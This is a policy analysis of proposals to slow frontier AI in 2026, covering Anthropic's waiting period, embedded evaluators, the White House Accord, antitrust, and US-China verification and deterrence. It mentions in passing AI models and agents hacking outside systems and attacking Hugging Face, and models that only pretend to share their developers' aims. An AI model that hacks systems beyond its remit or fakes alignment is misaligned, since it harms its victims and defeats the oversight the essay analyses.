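Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down alone when safety required it. In June 2026 it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, but said the other leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). But by the end of November, Anthropic was delaying some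 of its own work without waiting for competitors.

Amodei calls Anthropic's broader strategy a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market forces push others to copy it. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

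This could change the payoffs without any penalty. If better staff and more loyal customers made slowing down worth over 2 extra units to A, A would slow down whatever B did. But an inexpensive safety practice is easier to copy than a delay that makes a company lose its lead. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He also considers Anthropic's idea of the top far too low.

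### Evaluators inside the companies

An agreement between competitors needs somebody they all trust to check it, and embedded evaluators could do this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had given six METR employees workspace and company equipment to work with internal tools. Such access lets an evaluator examine how a company trains and uses a model, instead of testing only the finished product.

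According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need to understand how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

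These rules handle financial ties better than personal ones. Gyges argues that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the company would normally have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff were held to the same standard. This is a reason to use several evaluators with different backgrounds, though few people have the necessary expertise.

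Confidentiality is another difficulty. METR publishes its findings, but Anthropic can remove non-public information from them. METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's conclusions depend on it. Competitors might want to see some of what Anthropic removed from the November assessment before believing that the company had slowed down.

An evaluator could get around this by publishing a simple verdict, such as whether staff had used a new model for research before they were allowed to. Competitors would then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That would be easier if the same evaluators, using the same tests, worked at every company. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, similarly says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

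### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

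The three disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

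Both accounts could be partly true, since somebody can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders can't judge how serious any breach was without knowing what the researchers shared. But the three also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, which could happen even if the dismissals were justified. Employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing with evaluators in advance on what staff may share and letting an outside body settle disputes.

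### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

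1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that problems are fixed.

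The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump told reporters it was "morally binding". None of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. In the payoff table, the accord adds some verification but no penalty.

It could still make some failures less likely. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them if its members had been willing to overrule the executives.

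The signatories disagreed about what should come next. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord allows for later laws but doesn't commit anyone to passing them.

### Sixty days by law, fourteen by choice

Amodei's November essay proposes such a law for companies at or near the frontier. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The law would have five main elements:

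1. Companies assess a frontier model's risks whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators employee-like access.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency can lengthen the wait.
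5. The government can block training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

During Anthropic's own 14-day wait, staff may use a new model for safety and security but not to make later models more capable. Anthropic has also delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. Parekh reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. He also reports that it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its tools for detecting misuse. Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay. The delay helped free people to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

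The waits would probably gain little time. Two papers estimate the delay using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much later AI would fully automate AI research and become able to do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much later superintelligence would arrive.

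| Length of wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The estimates are very uncertain, and they aren't independent because they rely on the same model. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The effect would be smaller if a company could improve its models in steps too small to trigger the rule, or use a partly trained version before the wait began.

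The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. At the current doubling time, a model 60 days behind the newest can handle tasks about 71% as long. If task length doubled every month, it could handle tasks only about 25% as long. The wait therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest, as does the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. This fits Amodei's description of the wait as a "control rod" for the loop in which AI improves AI.

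Delaying a training run achieves even less if other research continues. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer, and he also wants limits on the computing power companies use for AI research.

Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to a system that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days. He objects most to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome.

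In the payoff table, if both companies are racing and A slows down alone, A's result falls from 2 to 0 and B's rises from 2 to 12. But each company's expected loss from a disaster falls from 8 to 4, because only one of them is still racing. So a company that stops alone can make everyone safer if each racer adds its own danger. If most of the danger comes from whichever company leads, stopping alone mainly changes which company leads, unless it persuades others to follow.

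### Antitrust law and a leaked bill

Companies could try to avoid this problem by agreeing to slow down, but they would risk breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer customers. Acting for the sake of safety may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards, but an agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly would be much harder to defend.

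On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the subscribers claim the leaders' public support for slowing down amounts to an illegal agreement. They will need more than similar public statements to prove this, since competitors may reach the same view independently. American law largely protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation, so the employees' July statement was legally safer than a private deal would have been.

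Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for safety talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered the question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies predict what regulators will challenge, but it would not stop customers from suing. A law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 days would avoid much of the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree with one another.

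Anthropic had been circulating its own federal bill before Amodei published his November proposals. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

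The November essay is stricter on all three points. Amodei now wants the government to test models or license the testers, and to use a defined administrative process to block any model that poses an unacceptable risk. In passages Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei also says that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from claims for harm. The change suggests that public criticism can influence a company's proposals, although Congress has not passed either version.

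### Pressure from investors and lenders

A company that slows down also has to satisfy its investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Basu reports that in its leaked prospectus, the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The shares later dipped below their initial price of $83. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its waiting period and training delay, they rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors saw these small delays as a serious threat.

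OpenAI postponed its own public share sale, which may spare it some pressure from the stock market. But private investors also expect growth, and the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Debt leaves a company less room to slow down, because the company has to pay interest whether or not its models improve. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Next Web reported in October that, by Bloomberg's count, five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years.

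The financial cost of a slowdown depends mainly on how companies use their chips during it. Suppose a company has spent $50 billion on chips that last five years. They lose $10 billion in value a year, so leaving them idle for six weeks would cost about $1.2 billion. If the company used them to serve paying customers instead, it might bring in more money during those weeks than it would have by training a new model. Lenders therefore have more reason to oppose limits on selling existing models than a short limit on training. A longer limit on training would worry them more, because companies are doing much of their spending in the expectation that better models will attract new customers.

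### Which measures bind anyone

None of these measures legally requires a company to slow down. The accord carries no penalties, Amodei's law is only a proposal, and OpenAI and Anthropic can end their own restrictions. A public promise can still have some legal force, because consumer and securities laws forbid companies from misleading customers and investors. A company that claimed to be waiting 14 days but secretly didn't could face lawsuits. But Anthropic describes its steps as experiments, so it can end them openly without breaking a promise.

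Nobody has yet measured a slowdown either. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's models had been improving faster, and both Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stronger flagship models that month. Progress might have been faster without OpenAI's interruptions, but the published data aren't enough to tell by how much. Anthropic announced its waiting period only on 30 November, and its training delay will affect models that don't exist yet.

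Even if the 14-day wait works as Lifland expects, its effect may be too small to detect, because a delay of a few weeks would be well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. Evaluators could check compliance much more easily by inspecting records of which model staff used for each piece of research. The short wait may therefore be most useful as practice, giving companies and evaluators a chance to find loopholes before a law imposes a longer one.

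## Whether the United States can slow down without being overtaken

A law that bound every American company would not bind a single Chinese one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the objection bluntly in September, in remarks reported by Axios: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "nothing else matters". David Sacks makes a similar case against a national slowdown. At full strength, the argument runs:

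1. A slowdown restrains only the countries that accept it.
2. China would refuse, or would agree and carry on in secret.
3. Within months, Chinese models would be the most capable in the world.
4. The most capable AI brings decisive military and economic power.
5. A slowdown meant to keep people in control would therefore hand control to the Chinese government.

Supporters of pacing accept much of this. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the claim that China would jump ahead if America slowed was "absolutely correct". In his June essay, he wrote that a country with powerful AI fighting one three years behind might be like Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that AI could let China's government repress people without relying on human enforcers.

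If China took the lead, its laboratories might also be less careful. According to Anthropic, which competes with them, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI, the US government's testing body, used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

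In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. The second question is better, because the fifth step works only if the winner can control what it builds. So the objection to slowing down is strongest for people who think alignment is fairly easy, and much weaker for those who share MIRI's view.

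### Spending the lead

Amodei says that, without an agreement, democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead. If Chinese models are six months behind and improve as fast as American models have been, American companies can give up six months of progress before they lose the lead. They could stop for six months or work at half speed for a year.

American developers would have more time before China caught up if Chinese developers depended on American work. The table shows how long China would take to catch up from six months behind.

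| American speed | China's progress is independent | Half of China's progress depends on American progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 24 months |
| 90% of full speed | 5 years | 10 years |

The longest the United States can delay without being overtaken is its lead divided by the share of China's progress that would continue without American help. By the time China catches up, the United States has given up six months of progress in every case in the middle column and 12 months in every case in the last column.

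The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months in raw capability, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. These figures imply that China would then advance at one to two thirds of its present speed.

No government would want to give up its whole lead. If the estimate of a six-month lead could be wrong by two months, and officials wanted to keep two months in reserve, they could safely give up only two. They might do better to wait before slowing down. If AI doubled the pace of American research while Chinese research continued at its old pace, a six-month lead would grow to 18 months within a year. But if they wait, the pause may start after the danger has arrived.

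### Seven months behind, or three

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, then counts the months between the first American model to reach a score and the first Chinese model to match it. In October 2025, it had used the same index to estimate that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. That figure includes American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, so it doesn't measure China's position. Both estimates predate the strongest models of 2026. In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead and called such estimates uncertain.

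Benchmarks can understate or overstate how far China is behind. A developer that tunes its models to well-known tests will look closer to the frontier than it is. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. If American companies withhold their best models for four months longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is four months wider than the published one. But Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping more of their best models closed, so the lag of open-weight models may increasingly overstate China's lag.

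The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, loopholes in chip controls and copying. A country with few chips can also concentrate them on one large training run, though it will have fewer left for experiments and customers.

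### What widens or closes the gap

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent says China has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own chips. He believes Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

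Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports on a November rule that makes overseas data centres identify their users if they serve companies in China and several other countries. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need extra licences. The rule followed an outcry over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

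Chip controls work slowly because they don't remove chips that a country already has. They probably do more to widen a lead over several years than to protect it during a six-month slowdown. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and a crackdown on copying could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the United States used all of that lead, it could delay for one to two years without being overtaken, even if Chinese progress didn't depend on American progress. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, so its estimate needs an independent check.

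Theft could suddenly end an American lead. A frontier model is a set of files, and a spy who copies its parameters gets the result of the training without paying for it. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against hackers with a government's resources, so China might get superhuman AI right after the United States does, no matter how fast American companies race. It suggests that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could leave the United States further ahead when a lead matters most.

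Distilling a model from its answers is slower than stealing it, but harder to stop, because a company has to let customers see its model's answers and someone can spread the questions over thousands of accounts. The AI Futures Project claims that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer new algorithms and models to steal.

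The claim is plausible, but nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on copying. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April is a partial test, because it made the model's answers harder to collect. If Chinese developers take much longer to match Mythos Preview than they took to match earlier models, copying probably matters a lot. If they take the usual seven months or so, the middle column of the table is more accurate.

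Better security would do more than slower research to protect the American lead. If half of China's progress came from copying American companies, and those companies could block all copying, China would advance at half its current speed however fast they moved. They could then run at half speed indefinitely and keep their lead. No company can block all copying, but the more they block, the less of their lead they would lose by slowing down.

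### How each side could check the other

An agreement could give both countries far more time than a lead can. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement could gain them years or even decades. But each government would need to know that the other was keeping its word. MIRI's draft treaty relies mainly on tracking chips for this, which can be done in several ways.

| Method | What it could show | What it would miss |
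|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Smuggled chips, and what registered chips are doing |
| Data centre inspections | Whether chips are training models or serving users | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Monitoring of power use | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, or chips hidden inside a factory |
| Mechanisms on the chip | The chip's location or the kind of work it does | Older chips, chips made elsewhere and skilled tampering |

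The inspectors' greatest advantage is that a secret project would have to be large. To match GPT-6 Astra's training, an estimated 940 septillion operations, within six months, it would need roughly 150,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. With cooling, the chips would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the buildings, the power lines and the heat.

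That advantage shrinks every year as algorithms improve. A run of 10^25 operations, about the scale of GPT-4, would need only 1,600 of the same chips and two megawatts, which a factory could easily hide. If the computation needed keeps halving every eight months, then in a little over four years a secret project could train a model as capable as Astra with a run of that size. Power monitoring could therefore support a short agreement well, but it would become less reliable the longer the agreement lasted.

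Chip registries have to be very accurate. If the world had 30 million chips like the H100, a registry that was 99% complete would still miss 300,000, enough for two secret runs the size of Astra's. Newsday mentions a Senate proposal to make the Commerce Department track AI chips so that they don't reach unauthorised places. Chips could help with tracking by answering signals from computers at known locations. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds can't be more than 750 kilometres away. This method shows where a chip is but not what it is being used for.

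Inspectors could learn more from network taps, devices that record the traffic between chips. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas answering a customer's question often takes only a few chips. But chips doing reinforcement learning spend much of their time generating answers, so their traffic looks more like everyday use. Taps might also reveal users' private data or a company's methods. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI inspector could examine secret material and then have its memory wiped. Both governments would have to trust that inspector, and they would probably disagree about who should build it.

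On-chip mechanisms also have a political problem. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any such features. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a device designed in America unless their own engineers can take it apart, and American officials would feel the same about a Chinese one. So few people work on verification that neither side has much technology to offer yet.

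Inspectors have to find a large violation before the cheating country gains a dangerous lead, but they can miss some small ones. If two equally advanced countries were both developing AI at half speed and one secretly returned to full speed, it would gain a lead of half a month of full-speed progress for every month it went undetected. If inspectors caught it within four months, its lead would be at most two months.

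### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed relying on fear instead of trust. They expect a government that sees a rival about to gain AI dominance to sabotage the rival's project. The government might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Because each side knows this, neither should try to race far ahead. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists between the great powers.

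MAIM's main attraction is that it needs no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments strengthen it by making clear which projects would provoke which response, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project, still requires much of the same information as a treaty. A government can't deter a project it can't see, and a company that improves its models a little every week gives no obvious signal that it has gone too far. Nuclear deterrence mostly threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, while MAIM threatens an attack based on a forecast, so governments might strike too early or too late. A training run can also fail because of an ordinary bug, which a nervous government could mistake for sabotage. And a cyberattack that delays a rival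 by three months would have to be repeated every three months to keep it from advancing.

The threat to destroy data centres may be more useful for enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one. The AI Futures Project worries about the stock of chips that would remain if an agreement collapsed, so its *Plan A* includes "mutually assured compute destruction". This might discourage either side from leaving, but it would also give both governments a standing reason to plan attacks on each other's data centres.

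### Missiles and recombinant DNA

Nuclear arms control shows that hostile governments can limit a technology they both consider vital. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The missile limits of 1972 relied on satellites to count silos. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites only in 1988, under a treaty signed in 1987. The superpowers started with what they could check from a distance. By analogy, a first AI agreement might cover only training runs that need hundreds of megawatts.

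AI differs from nuclear missiles in several ways that weaken the comparison. The chips that train a frontier model can also serve paying customers, whereas missiles do nothing for the economy. AI models can be copied over the internet, and they become easier to build every eight months, unlike warheads. Each superpower could also tolerate some cheating on missile limits, because a few hidden missiles on the other side would not have stopped it from striking back. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a few months of undetected cheating could matter much more.

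Biological weapons are the most discouraging precedent. The 1972 convention that banned them had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and went largely undetected for years. Germs resemble AI algorithms more than missiles do, because a small team can work on either in an ordinary building.

Supporters of a pause cite the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, where about 140 people, mostly scientists, agreed to resume most of the experiments they had put on hold. They matched precautions to the estimated danger, with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria for riskier work, and kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. The meeting is the best evidence that researchers can stop, agree on rules and start again.

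But those scientists mostly relied on public grants, so agencies could enforce the rules by withholding them. The biotechnology industry barely existed, and nobody had borrowed billions of dollars to build laboratories. Asilomar also did nothing to restrain military work. The Soviet government was expanding its secret weapons programme at about the same time, partly to exploit the new genetics. An agreement among AI researchers could fail in the same way if it left out their governments.

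### China's rules and the September hotline

China already regulates AI in ways that the United States does not. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and data, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. These rules exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public, so they would not have covered an internal prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face. A framework that Chinese regulators supported in September 2025 warns that people could lose control of AI, but it isn't binding. None of these measures limits how fast Chinese companies may improve their models.

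During his state visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). He and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

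The channel could be useful in an incident like the one in July, when Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have suspected the US government. Washington could have quickly sent a message explaining what had happened, if OpenAI had worked it out in time. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements don't specify who will staff the channel or what must happen after an alert.

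Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, he announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action that uses AI. AsiaOne quotes him as saying this has "nothing to do with competition", though he still wants American laboratories to stay ahead.

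At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to work together on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent predicts that China won't pause, though its government talks more readily about coordination than his own does. Xi's words are weak evidence against that prediction, because the country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the leading country to coordinate, and "human control" may mean control by the Communist Party.

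The hotline has a mildly encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, and signed a ban on most nuclear tests less than two months later. The hotline may not have led to the treaty, since both came after the scare of the Cuban missile crisis, but it did show that the two governments could agree on something small.

### Signs that a joint slowdown could work

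Verification is the first thing to test. American and Chinese engineers could take turns hiding training runs in a group of data centres while the other side tried to find them. If inspectors found all of 20 hidden runs, they could be 95% confident of catching at least 86% of similar ones. Undeclared sites would need a separate exercise, because inspectors can't tap the networks of sites they don't know about.

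A Chinese rule that covered models used only inside companies would be much stronger evidence than another speech, especially if foreign inspectors could see the records. A serious alert sent through the new channel would be too, if it embarrassed the country sending it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least decide who answers calls on that channel and which incidents require one.

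The governments could then try a short, matched slowdown. In six months at half speed, the United States would lose at most three months of a six-month lead, even if China cheated from the first day and never depended on American work. Inspectors could not detect the cheating in time from benchmarks alone, since the measured gap has varied by ten months since 2023. They would have to find it in chip records, network traffic and power use, and American companies would have to open the same records to Chinese inspectors.
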